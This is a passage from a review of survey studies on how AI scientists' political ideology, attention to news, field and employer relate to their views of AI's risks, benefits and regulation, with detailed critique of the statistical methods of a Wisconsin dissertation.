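Comparing supportive scientists with ambivalent ones is a better test of whether ideology is associated with perceived harm, because both groups expect the gains but only the ambivalent scientists think most of the harms are likely. The odds ratios for being supportive rather than ambivalent are 1.11 per step of economic conservatism and 1.15 per step of social conservatism, and neither is significant. The link between ideology and perceived risk is therefore clear on the full seven-point scale but faint in the classes. One reason may be that the three response levels used to form the classes combine "likely" and "certain".

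The disagreement about AI in this sample is largely between people who are liberal to different degrees. Supportive scientists were the most conservative of the five classes, but their averages of 2.84 on economic issues and 2.43 on social issues were still on the liberal side of moderate. Skeptical scientists averaged 2.26 and 1.78.

### Are moderates more ambivalent?

Bao hypothesized that scientists at either political extreme would be less likely to be ambivalent, meaning that they perceive both high risks and high benefits, reasoning that moderates find it easier to reconcile competing values. Bao judged the hypothesis partly supported because the more liberal scientists were more likely to be skeptical than ambivalent.

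That result fits the hypothesis, but it fits a simpler explanation equally well, which is that the further left scientists are, the more they doubt the benefits of AI. The regression can't distinguish between the two because it applies the same odds ratio to every step along the scale, whether from very liberal to liberal or from moderate to conservative. It therefore can't show ambivalence peaking at "moderate" in the comparison with skeptics.

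The hypothesis could still be right if strong conservatives were more likely to be in the supportive class, which is one-sided in the other direction, than in the ambivalent class. The odds ratios of 1.11 and 1.15 are in that direction but are too uncertain to rely on. The class averages are evidence against it, because supportive scientists were on average closer to the middle of both scales than scientists in any other class. This isn't decisive, since a class with people at both ends of a scale can also average near the middle.

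A better test would score each scientist by distance from "moderate", or treat the five answers as separate categories, and check whether ambivalence declines toward both ends of the scale. Even then, the survey has so few strong conservatives that it would mainly test whether ambivalence declines toward the liberal end.

### Political content in the risk and benefit items

The questions about AI may also have partly measured respondents' political views. Inequality is the clearest example among the risks. Someone who thinks markets tend to widen inequality will probably expect AI to widen it too, and might say the same of any new technology that replaces workers. Their answer would then reflect their view of the economy more than their view of AI.

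Conservatives may see more benefit in military and surveillance uses of AI, since they often treat national security and terrorism as priorities. A conservative who thinks highly of the armed forces may expect them to use AI well, while a liberal who distrusts surveillance may doubt that it makes anyone safer.

Bao may have added to the imbalance by dropping the item on whether AI would change what it means to be human, a prospect that might trouble religious and socially conservative scientists more than most. The American left emphasises most of the remaining risks.

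Some other survey results support this reading. Skeptical scientists, the most liberal class, doubted the security benefits more than the economic and health ones. If they simply disliked AI, they would presumably have doubted all four benefits about equally.

The political content of the items seems to be only part of the explanation, because skeptical and supportive scientists also differed on statements with no obvious political slant. On a five-point scale, agreement that AI applications will have unintended consequences averaged 4.58 among skeptics and 3.89 among supporters. Bao also asked how concerned they were that AI would worsen various kinds of discrimination. Skeptics were 1.52 points more concerned than supporters about discrimination by race, a central issue in liberal politics, and 1.58 points more concerned about discrimination by health risk, which is much less partisan.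 Their worry seems fairly general. These are differences between classes, though, and the classes differ in more than ideology.

A separate regression for each of the eight items would settle this, but the dissertation reports only the combined scales. If ideology predicted answers about inequality and terrorism but not about health and jobs, the political content of the items would explain most of the association. If it predicted all eight about equally, liberals and conservatives would seem to differ in their general expectations of AI.

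In the questionnaire, Bao also asked whether the federal government should regulate each of ten AI applications, including chatbots, self-driving vehicles, personalised medicine, data-driven policing and lethal autonomous weapons. The answers would be even more useful here, because they could show whether liberal scientists want more regulation of AI in general or mainly where the police and the military use it. None of the dissertation's four studies uses them.

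The finding that liberal scientists perceive more risk may not extend to loss of human control over AI. Bao asked when human-level AI would arrive but not whether people would be able to control it. A system that escaped control could harm people of every class and party, so fear of it might depend less on ideology than fear of inequality does.

### Ideology and cultural values in the 2021 surveys

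O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did ask about specific applications. In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students who were finishing a graduate course in AI. Most of the students had jobs in computing, but only 12 percent worked directly in AI, so they are better described as technology workers than as AI scientists. The students received extra course credit for taking part, and their response rate was 62 percent, far higher than in the surveys of published researchers.

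The researchers asked both groups about AI in general and in six settings: predictive policing, job automation, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, personalised recommendations and autonomous weapons. In each case they asked whether respondents supported using AI, whether it should be managed carefully, and whether the government should regulate it. They measured political orientation on a single five-point scale, which cannot separate economic from social ideology.

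For the public, the researchers fitted a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together. In the model, political orientation, demographic traits and four cultural values predict how much people think AI will benefit them and society. These factors and perceived benefit then predict support for using, managing and regulating AI. The four values are individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion, and techno-skepticism, meaning discomfort with new technology and distrust of the people who develop it. The model can separate a direct link between conservatism and opposition to regulation from an indirect link through perceived benefit. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove that influence runs in the direction they assumed, because models that assume different directions can fit the same data equally well.

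In the public sample, conservatives perceived less benefit from AI and were less supportive of its use, but they were also less supportive of government regulation. In general, perceived benefit was strongly associated with support for using AI and much less strongly with support for regulating it.

This is a serious problem for any attempt to infer how ideology relates to views on regulation from how it relates to perceived risk and benefit, as readers of the Wisconsin results must. Conservatives may oppose regulation because of their views on government, regardless of what they expect from AI. If the same is true of AI scientists, the modest coefficients for perceived risk could understate how much ideology matters for their views on regulation.

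Cultural values added information that political orientation and demographics did not. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed the paths from the four values to the outcomes, their model explained 8 percent of the variance in support for government regulation, down from 20 percent. The share explained for support for using AI barely changed, from 47 to 46 percent, partly because the model still included perceived benefit. Liberal-to-conservative scales like those in the Wisconsin survey may therefore miss much of how values relate to views on regulation.

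The six settings also provide the best evidence that a question's political content matters. Conservative members of the public were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of it for predictive policing and autonomous weapons. This may help explain why conservatives perceived less benefit than liberals in this survey but more in Bao's, where half the benefit items concerned security. Conservative AI scientists are also probably more favourable to AI than other conservatives, because conservatives who dislike AI are unlikely to make a career of it.

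There were too few technology workers to fit the same model to them, but their averages can be compared with the public's. On a scale from −2 (strong liberal) to 2 (strong conservative), the workers averaged −0.52 and the public −0.01. The workers were also less individualistic and more egalitarian. Their support for government regulation differed from the public's by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale. Based on ideology alone, the workers would be expected to support it more than the public did, since liberals in the public sample were more supportive. Some other difference between the groups, perhaps the workers' greater comfort with technology, may have offset the effect of their politics.

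The workers wanted more government regulation of predictive policing and autonomous weapons than the public did. That fits their liberal leanings, but it could also come from knowing more about how such systems fail.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also ran simpler regressions for the workers, which they had not planned in advance. Individualists tended to support using AI more, and techno-skeptics less, much as in the public. These regressions tested cultural values against support for use, so they do not estimate how a technology worker's ideology relates to support for regulation.

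### Ideology and regulation of AI that can feel

Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers about their political views and about regulation, but only the regulation of AI systems with subjective experience (the capacity to perceive and feel). Their exploratory regressions also included age, gender, use of AI and religiosity, but in the main paper they focus on comparing researchers with the public and do not discuss the regression results there.

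The researchers disagreed enough about regulation that ideology could explain some of the differences. When asked whether governments should pass regulation now, 41 percent agreed and 40 percent disagreed, while 66 percent of the US public wanted regulation now. The researchers agreed more about the extreme options, with 78 percent rejecting the idea that governments should never regulate such systems and 66 percent opposing a ban.

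Researchers were much keener on action by companies. Sixty-eight percent thought developers should start putting safeguards in place now, while 41 percent wanted immediate regulation. Economic conservatives might be expected to prefer voluntary measures to law, but researchers may instead have wanted developers to act first because they doubted that legislators understood the problem. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whose expertise matters for deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience, researchers rated policymakers lowest of the eight options, at 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, and technical AI experts highest, at 3.0. The wording also differed, since the statement about safeguards did not specify which risks they should prevent, or to whom.

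Any association with political views in this sample would be hard to compare with Bao's. The researchers had published at international conferences, and some were in China and Israel, where being on the left or right can imply quite different views about what the state should do.

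## Attention to political news

Attention to political news has the largest standardised coefficient in Bao's model of perceived risk, ahead of both kinds of ideology. This variable measures how closely scientists follow politics, so a strong liberal and a strong conservative can get the same score.

### What the questions record

Bao asked about news before asking anything about AI's effects. The scientists rated how much attention they generally paid to news stories on five topics, from 1 (none) through 3 (some) to 5 (a lot). Political news attention is the average of the ratings for national government and politics and for international affairs. The scientists averaged 3.6, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The two ratings correlated at 0.66, so scientists who followed one topic tended to follow the other. In the spring of 2022, following international affairs probably meant following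 the war in Ukraine.

The score measures attention to political news, but not exposure to it, choice of outlet, partisan slant or attention to news about AI. Suppose three scientists all answer "quite a bit" to both questions. One reads a conservative website, another reads a liberal newspaper, and the third follows foreign elections and hasn't seen a story about AI for months. All three score 4. A fourth scientist leaves a news channel on all day but rarely listens, so she answers "very little". She scores lower than the others, although she is exposed to more political news.

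The other three ratings make up the index of science news attention. They cover science and technology in general, the ethical implications of emerging technologies, and the regulation of emerging technologies. Scientists averaged 3.6 on this index too, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The items on ethics and regulation are close to what Bao was trying to explain. A scientist who already thinks AI is dangerous or badly regulated has a reason to read about both topics, so some link between this index and perceived risk would be unsurprising even if news influenced no one.

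### How news attention relates to expected harms and gains

Bao predicted that attention to political news would be associated with higher perceived risk and lower perceived benefit, and that attention to science news would be associated with the opposite. The results supported only half of each prediction.

| | Risk, β | Risk, points per step | Benefit, β | Benefit, points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
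| Political news attention | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 |
| Science news attention | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

A scientist who pays no attention to political news and one who pays a lot are four steps apart on the attention scale. If they are alike in ideology, age, field and everything else in the model, their perceived risk is expected to differ by 4 × 0.19, or 0.76 points on the seven-point scale. The standard error is 0.03 per step, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1 point. The 0.76-point estimate equals the expected difference between a scientist who is very liberal on both ideology scales and one who is very conservative on both.

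Few pairs of scientists differ by that much, because an average score of "none" is almost three standard deviations below the mean. A comparison between "some" and "a lot" is more realistic and gives a difference of 0.38 points.

Political news also has the largest coefficient in the model partly because Bao measured ideology with two overlapping scales, which split its association with perceived risk between them. When the two ideology coefficients are combined, allowing for the correlation between the scales, a one-standard-deviation difference in their joint prediction corresponds to a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations in perceived risk, the same as for political news. The survey therefore shows that following politics adds information beyond ideology, but not that it matters more. After Bao accounted for ideology and other values, the two news measures together explained a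 further 3.5 percent of the variance in perceived risk, but only a further 0.3 percent of the variance in perceived benefit.

Attention to political news doesn't seem to be a second measure of liberalism. Liberal scientists expected less gain from AI. If scientists who followed political news closely were more liberal than their answers on the ideology scales suggested, they should have expected less gain too, but there was no detectable sign that they did.

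The attitude classes show the same pattern. Each step up in attention to political news multiplies the odds of being supportive rather than ambivalent by 0.75. Of every 100 scientists in those two classes, about 36 are supportive; about 30 would be in an otherwise similar group one step more attentive. Supportive and ambivalent scientists differ over AI's harms. Skeptical and ambivalent scientists differ over its gains, and attention to political news does not significantly predict which of those two classes a scientist is in (odds ratio 1.04).

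| Average attention | Ambivalent | Supportive | Skeptical | Ambiguous | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political news | 3.65 | 3.38 | 3.72 | 3.55 | 3.38 |
| Science news | 3.64 | 3.55 | 3.64 | 3.53 | 3.44 |

Bao also concludes from these averages that following a balance of political and science news helps scientists hold ambivalent views. The ambivalent scientists do have nearly equal scores for attention to the two kinds of news, but so do the ambiguous ones, and the skeptical scientists' two scores are fairly close. The classes didn't differ significantly in attention to science news.

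The regressions don't test the idea of balance either, because they add the separate effects of the two kinds of news and include no term for their combination. By these estimates, a scientist two steps higher on both measures would perceive 0.58 points more risk but only 0.12 points more benefit.

### What US outlets report about AI

Whether political news could make scientists more worried depends on its content. Bao cites a study by Shaikh and Moran of how US media covered facial recognition from January to July 2020. Right-leaning outlets mentioned more abuses by foreign governments, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on ethical problems such as the misuse of personal data. Readers of either kind of outlet would have learned that the technology could do harm.

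Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere (2023), in *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 7,840 articles and found more aversion to AI in liberal-leaning media than in conservative-leaning media. Their mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association runs through a third factor, suggested that the difference came from liberal-leaning media's greater concern that AI would magnify social biases. Coverage also became more negative after George Floyd's death in May 2020, which made Americans more sensitive to such biases.

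Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023) presents this work as a way to learn which parts of society are more averse to AI. The researchers analysed articles, not readers, so any conclusion about readers' views has to be inferred. Liberal-leaning outlets may make their audiences wary of AI, or may write for audiences who are already wary.

A later study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compared which AI harms news outlets cover. It used a language model to identify the harms described in articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, then sorted the harms into seven categories. The 7,893 US articles came from 69 outlets, which the study grouped by political leaning using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table gives the share of each side's articles that covered each of four categories.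 One article could cover several.

| Harm | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use of AI | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Many of the right-wing outlets' articles on discrimination concerned bias against conservatives, which helps explain the high figure for those outlets. Examples included chatbots that favoured left-wing sources and Google's Gemini depicting the American founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour and about the arrest of a pregnant woman whom a facial recognition system had wrongly matched to a carjacking suspect. On malicious use, right-wing outlets described governments using AI to suppress conservative opinion, and left-wing outlets described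 AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories.

These findings are consistent with those of Yi and colleagues, because an outlet can be more favourable to AI overall and still report many harms when it criticises AI. They suggest that conservatives who follow political news may also worry about AI, but about different things. On Bao's questionnaire, a reader of right-wing outlets might give high ratings to items about AI threatening personal liberties or giving some people too much power, while a reader of left-wing outlets might be more likely to expect AI to worsen inequality.

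The study by Allaham and colleagues is only a rough guide to what the Wisconsin scientists had been reading. Most of the period it covers came after the scientists answered the survey, and several of the examples involve chatbots that did not exist at the time of the survey. The researchers also could not retrieve paywalled articles, which may matter because many university scientists probably read newspapers that charge for access. Only 5.8 percent of the US sample, about 460 articles, came from right-wing outlets.

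If the two sides report different harms, the same amount of attention could also affect liberals and conservatives differently. *In AI We Trust* (2025), an analysis of a national survey of US adults, provides some evidence of this. The link between people's media diets and their trust in those who manage AI differed significantly between liberals and conservatives. Bao estimated a single coefficient for all scientists, which may be a poor estimate for conservatives because the sample leans liberal.

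### Why attentive scientists might see more risk

Bao's explanation uses the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Journalists who write about science leave out much of the technical detail and say more about what a discovery means for society. A scientist who follows political news therefore comes across stories about police misusing facial recognition or algorithms treating minorities unfairly. When later answering a questionnaire about how likely AI is to threaten personal liberties, the scientist recalls those stories and judges the harm to be more likely.

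This need not be a bias. Critics say that AI scientists know too little about how their systems affect vulnerable groups, and some may learn about these effects from the news. In a 2018 blog post that Bao quotes, Hecht and other computer scientists proposed that authors should have to address any negative impact of their work that had received significant media coverage. They evidently thought researchers could learn something useful about their own field from the press.

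If availability is the explanation, the association should be strongest for the harms that the news covers most, and it should change when coverage changes. Political news should also raise expectations of any benefits it reports. It had no such effect here, so the explanation works only if political news about AI is mostly about harm. Large studies that Bao cites found that coverage of AI over several decades was more positive than negative, or at least not biased against it, so political coverage would have to be more negative than the rest. That is plausible, since new discoveries tend to be announced in science and business news, but the studies of slant described above don't test it because they compare outlets, not sections within them.

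News itself may have little to do with the association. People who follow politics closely tend to be interested in power, and to ask who gains and who loses from any new development. They might ask this about AI without having read a story about it. If so, attention to political news would be associated mainly with the items about power, liberty and inequality, and less with the one about jobs. The choice of outlet would hardly matter, and the same people would also see more risk in other technologies. Without results for each item, or a measure of political interest separate from news attention, the dissertation can't distinguish this explanation from the first.

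Distrust may also be part of the explanation. Earlier research by the communication scholars Chen and Wen found that people in Taiwan who regularly followed political news tended to trust corporations less and to doubt that companies would use AI benignly. A scientist who reads every day about corporate lobbying and government failures might not object to AI itself but still expect those in charge of it to misuse it. This would fit the Wisconsin results well, because such a scientist could still expect AI to improve health and strengthen the economy.

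Worry about AI could also lead scientists to follow politics, but this explanation looks weaker than the others. Worried scientists would presumably turn first to news about the ethics and regulation of technology, yet the index that includes those topics has a smaller coefficient for perceived risk (0.07) than political news does (0.16). That index also includes general science news, which may be diluting a stronger association with the ethics and regulation items. It's also hard to see why concern about AI would make someone pay more attention to international affairs in general. Separate coefficients for all five topics would help to settle this.

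Some people tend to choose high answers on any scale. This habit would make news attention correlate with both perceived risk and perceived benefit, so it can't account for the political news result. It could account for some of the science news result, where the coefficients for risk and benefit are both small, positive and almost equal.

### News attention among the public

Bao and colleagues' *Whose AI?* draws on a 2020 survey of US adults. According to Bao's summary, people who paid substantially more attention to political news than to science news tended to be skeptical of AI, and people with a more even balance tended to be ambivalent. Among scientists, by contrast, attention to political news does not distinguish the skeptical class from the ambivalent one.

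A likely reason is that the public depends on the media to learn what AI is good for, while AI scientists see its uses firsthand. Someone outside the field who follows only political news may hear about little besides AI's harms. A scientist who hears the same news already has reasons to expect benefits, and so becomes ambivalent instead of skeptical. The comparison is imperfect because the public sample contained no supportive class, and for scientists the clearest contrast in political news attention is between supportive and ambivalent respondents.

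More recent data suggest that following news about the ethics of technology doesn't turn people against it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Among those who paid attention to news about the political or ethical implications of emerging technologies, 60.3 percent supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 52 percent of all respondents. The report describes attention as increasing support, but a single survey can't establish that. Education is an obvious confounder, since 60.7 percent of people with a four-year degree supported industry funding.

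This measure is more like the ethics and regulation items in Bao's science news index than a measure of attention to political news. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that scientists who followed science news expected slightly more benefit and slightly more risk from AI.

*Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, a study from Taiwan by Wen and Chen, compared the roles of ideology, knowledge and news. Wen and Chen surveyed 502 people in February 2020. None had formal training in AI or worked on it professionally, but 79 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. Wen and Chen asked about attention to science news across seven channels, from television to YouTube, but did not ask about political news. They tested knowledge of AI with 16 factual questions and measured ideology with questions on eight controversial referendum issues, including same-sex marriage,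 the death penalty and nuclear power.

Science news and knowledge were better predictors than ideology. People who followed science news more closely expected more benefit from AI. Wen and Chen predicted that they would also perceive less risk, but the results did not support this. Ideology had no significant relationship with expected benefit. More liberal respondents perceived less risk, the opposite of what Bao found among US scientists, so the American pattern may not hold for liberals in general. However, the ideology scale here includes Taiwan's official name and its system of military service, so it measures something rather different from a scale running from "very liberal" to "very conservative".

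### From news attention to views on regulation

Bao did not directly compare scientists' attention to political news with their views on regulation, but perceived risk allows a rough estimate. Scientists who perceived more risk tended to agree less that the rules for AI applications are sufficient (r = −0.33). Perceived risk differs by 0.76 points between a scientist who pays no attention to political news and one who pays a lot. If news attention were related to views on the rules only through perceived risk, these two scientists would differ by about 0.2 points, on a five-point scale, in agreement that the rules are sufficient. The difference between more typical scientists would be too small to notice.

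That assumption could easily be wrong. Scientists who follow Congress may know how few AI bills become law, and so think the existing rules are insufficient regardless of how much risk they perceive. This would make the true association larger than the estimate. They may also have lost confidence that Congress would write good rules, which might reduce support for new legislation even among scientists who are unhappy with the existing ones.

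The Taiwanese survey suggests that news can be related to support for regulation for reasons other than perceived risk. Wen and Chen asked whether people favoured government policies to guide AI, an international treaty, an agreement among scientists and rules for commercial development. They concluded that science news and knowledge of AI were associated with both support for regulation and higher expected benefits. People who expect a technology to be useful may want rules that let them rely on it.

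Following the news may also affect people's awareness of rules more than their support for them. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Interviewers asked separately whether people had recently seen or heard anything about AI in the media, talked about it with friends, or actively searched for information, which Bao's questions don't distinguish. The researchers used a Bayesian network, a model that maps which answers depend directly on which others. Interest in AI and active searching were the main influences on whether people had heard of the European Union's planned AI regulation. Support for legal requirements depended more on whether people thought those plans were adequate and which party they intended to vote for.

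In their German model, Cremaschi and colleagues assumed that media exposure and information-seeking could influence opinions about AI and its regulation, but not the reverse. The model therefore cannot show whether concern about AI makes people seek out news, and the finding that information-seeking drives awareness partly reflects this assumption. If a similar pattern holds for AI scientists, those who follow political news may be better informed about existing law without being more eager to add to it.

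## Field, training and workplace

Some AI scientists train models to find tumours on scans, while others study how algorithms wrongly flag people as fraudsters. Such differences in their work may explain why they disagree about AI, and their politics and news habits may matter little.

People judge a technology largely by what they have seen it do, and AI scientists see AI mostly in their jobs. A cancer researcher sees it succeed while a fraud researcher sees it fail, and each has colleagues who see the same things. Scientists at companies that sell AI also have salaries that depend on its growth. Liberal scientists might then perceive more risk only because more of them hold jobs in which AI's harms are visible. If so, scientists with the same job should agree about AI regardless of their politics, and those with the same politics but different jobs should often disagree.

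Bertoldo and colleagues, whose 2016 study Bao cites, found a similar split over nanotechnology. Researchers in different fields largely agreed about its benefits but not about its risks. Physicists and chemists thought the benefits clearly outweighed the risks, while toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists rated the two about equally.

A scientist's field is only part of this explanation. For example, someone who trained as a physicist may now build language models for a bank, work with economists and read a lot about algorithmic bias. The table shows which aspects of scientists' work Bao asked about and which Bao used to predict their views.

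| Aspect of work | What Bao asked | In the model of perceived risk? | In the model of who should have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Fields, with several answers allowed | Yes, as four groups | Yes, as four groups |
| Subfield | Areas of AI, such as robotics or ethics | No | No |
| Training | Highest degree and its year | No | No |
| Employer | Type of position and source of grants | No | No |
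| Collaboration | How often they work with each of four disciplines | Yes | No |
| Reading | How often they read about AI's ethics and social effects | No | Yes |
| Hands-on use of AI | Nothing | No | No |

Training is the hardest of these to study with the existing data, because Bao asked how advanced a scientist's degree was but not what subject it was in. Age offers a rough clue. Older scientists perceived slightly less risk (β = −0.09), about 0.15 points less on the seven-point scale for every 20 years of age. They may have learned a more optimistic view of technology as students, but they may just feel more secure in their careers.

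### Differences between four broad fields

Bao divided the scientists into 1,111 computer scientists, 506 physical scientists (including engineers and mathematicians), 382 life scientists (including medical researchers) and 261 social scientists (including economists and education researchers). The table shows how many points the other three groups differed from computer scientists on the seven-point scales when the other traits in the model were equal.

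| | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Life scientists | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| Physical scientists | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Social scientists | 0.04 | −0.10 |

Only the differences for life scientists are unlikely to be due to chance, and even they narrowly miss Bao's 1 percent threshold (p = 0.011 for risk and 0.012 for benefit). Life scientists' odds of being in the indifferent class rather than the ambivalent one were also 2.4 times those of computer scientists. That result easily passes the threshold, but it depends on a class that almost disappeared when Bao and colleagues reanalysed the survey for their 2025 article.

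Life scientists seem to expect less risk and less benefit from AI than computer scientists do. This difference is a poor explanation for the association with ideology, because conservative scientists perceived less risk but more benefit. If they perceived less risk because many of them were life scientists, they should have perceived less benefit too.

Field and collaboration together explained 0.7 percent of the variance in perceived risk beyond the traits Bao entered earlier, and 0.2 percent of the variance in perceived benefit, which is not statistically significant.

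The four groups are so broad that these small figures don't refute the idea that scientists' work shapes their views. Bao counted anyone who ticked computer science as a computer scientist, even if they had also ticked medicine or economics. A radiologist who ticked both medicine and computer science would therefore count as a computer scientist. Because Bao compared life scientists with this group, the overlap may hide part of the difference between them. The social science group combines economists, who may think first of growth, with sociologists, who may think first of inequality. If their views on AI differ from other scientists' views in opposite directions, the group's average will look much like everyone else's.

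The results make large differences between the broad groups unlikely. Given the standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07 points, the average life scientist probably differs from the average computer scientist by less than 0.3 points on either scale, and the other two groups probably differ by even less. Any large effect of scientists' work would have to come from differences within these groups.

### Field and views on regulation

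Field did not significantly predict which of Bao's five classes scientists belonged to on the question of who should have a say in new rules. That test may be too strict, because Bao's model also controlled for how much the scientists read about AI's social effects, how much risk they perceived and whether they thought it useful to divide the sciences into hard and soft. Field might influence opinions through these traits, and controlling for them would remove that part of its effect. Social scientists read more about AI's social effects than other respondents did (r = 0.11), and physical scientists read less (r = −0.17). Social scientists were also less likely to find the division into hard and soft sciences useful (r = −0.17).

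The estimates are also imprecise. Social scientists' odds of being industry-prioritized rather than inclusive were about 0.64 times those of computer scientists, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.1. The survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between the fields.

In Bao's correlations, which don't control for other variables, life scientists agreed slightly more than other respondents that the existing rules for AI applications are sufficient (r = 0.07). The difference is about 0.17 points on the five-point scale, less than a quarter of the gap between the supportive and skeptical classes. Neither physical nor social scientists differed significantly from other respondents on this question.

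### Wider collaboration and lower perceived risk

Bao expected scientists who worked with researchers from more disciplines to see both more risk and more benefit in AI, because their collaborators would show them sides of it that they had missed. The scientists reported how often they collaborated with researchers in the life, physical, computer and social sciences, and Bao counted how many of the four fields they had worked with at all in the previous three years. The average was 2.9.

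The result for risk was the opposite of what Bao expected. Each additional discipline a scientist had worked with was associated with 0.06 points less perceived risk. A scientist who had worked with all four disciplines would be expected to perceive only 0.18 points less risk than an otherwise similar scientist who had worked with one. Collaboration had no detectable association with perceived benefit.

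Bao suggests that collaboration makes scientists more confident that they can solve AI's problems together. Alternatively, people who collaborate widely may tend to apply AI to practical problems in other disciplines, and choose problems for which it works well. The count also treats all disciplines alike. Working with sociologists might raise perceived risk while working with physicists lowers it, and adding the two would hide both effects. Bao had the data to estimate a separate coefficient for each discipline but reported only the total.

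### Researchers who specialise in ethics or safety

The clearest sign that scientists' work predicts their views comes from subfields. In the Wisconsin survey, working on the ethics and societal impacts of AI correlated at 0.13 with perceived risk and −0.10 with perceived benefit. These correlations imply that specialists in this area rated the risks about 0.4 points higher than other respondents did and the benefits about 0.3 points lower.

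The 0.4-point difference in perceived risk between ethics specialists and their colleagues is larger than any between the four broad fields. It is about the same as the expected difference between an ordinary liberal and an ordinary conservative, although the figure for specialists is not adjusted for other traits. Ethics specialists perceive more risk and less benefit than their colleagues, as liberals do compared with conservatives. If many of these specialists are liberal, the association between ideology and views of AI may partly reflect their work in ethics.

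Bao did not include this subfield in the model of perceived risk. If specialists in ethics were half a step more liberal on social issues than other AI scientists (a correlation of about 0.2), the omission would exaggerate the coefficient for social ideology by roughly 0.13 × 0.2, or 0.026. The published coefficient is 0.11 in absolute value, so about three-quarters of it would remain. Ethics specialists would have to be implausibly liberal to account for the whole association.

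The omission could matter more for science news. Working on AI ethics had a correlation of 0.24 with attention to science news, which is unsurprising because Bao's measure includes news about the ethics of technology. By the same calculation, the subfield could account for up to two-fifths of the small association between attention to science news and perceived risk.

Researchers who work on AI safety, which includes preventing AI systems from escaping human control, also hold different views from their colleagues. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and asked how far they agreed with statements about AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

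| Statement | Safety researchers | Other academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

On the first statement, academics and industry professionals differed by 0.3 points, while safety researchers differed from both groups by at least 1.7 points. A researcher's specialism may therefore matter much more than whether they work at a university or a company. However, the averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so they were likely to agree with one another.

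Severin Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. He suggests that explaining these ideas better would make discussion of safety more effective. But people who already worry about catastrophe have more reason to study these ideas than people who find catastrophe far-fetched.

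### Reading about AI's social effects

Researchers who read about AI's ethics and social effects had a more inclusive view of who should have a say, but citing such work was not linked to this view. In Bao's data, frequent readers were less likely to find the rules for AI applications sufficient (r = −0.19). They also perceived slightly more risk, though this correlation was weaker (r = 0.09). It is again unclear whether the reading or the views came first.

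The contrast between reading and citing is surprising, because scientists who did one tended to do the other (r = 0.65). Bao suggests that reading is more accessible and may be enough to change attitudes. Citing may also depend on the kind of papers a scientist writes. Someone may read widely about algorithmic bias but have no reason to cite any of it in a paper about protein structures. Another scientist may cite a few articles because a publisher expects it. Since 2020, for example, the machine learning conference NeurIPS has asked authors to consider the social impact of their work.

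Bao also ran an experiment in which some scientists read a short article urging AI scientists and social scientists to work together, others read about gene-edited crops, and the rest read nothing. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they said they were to use social science in their own work. But reading two paragraphs is a weak test of what years of reading might do, and about a third of those who read an article could not correctly identify the journal it supposedly came from. The scientists had also already answered the questions on regulation, so the experiment can't show whether reading changes views on regulation.

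### Universities and companies

Bao's respondents included more than 350 scientists and engineers in industry, about as many as the life scientists, so comparing them with university scientists should reveal differences of about the size detectable for life scientists. Bao did not report this comparison. The best available one comes from the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who analysed 4,260 responses from researchers with papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, or computation and language. They invited every author of each paper, whereas Bao invited only corresponding authors.

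Respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States, and three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI. According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, its purpose was to understand researchers' values, their visions of AI's future and their opinions on the role of public voices. The 2026 paper compares answers by employer, gender and several attitudes, but not by political ideology.

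Researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were about as likely to agree that most people do not understand those risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. When asked for their single greatest worry, 7 percent of company researchers named hype and 9 percent named job losses, compared with 4 percent and 7 percent of university researchers. Almost no company researchers named environmental damage, compared with 2 percent of university researchers.

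University and industry researchers also gave similar answers when asked whether AI companies should need the creator's explicit permission before training models on text or images. Among university researchers, 47 percent thought they should, compared with 43 percent of industry researchers, and the difference was not statistically significant. If financial interest strongly shaped their views, industry researchers should have been much less willing to restrict material that their industry depends on. But many of them may work for firms that don't train large models. The survey also reached only people who publish, which excludes researchers at companies that keep their work secret.

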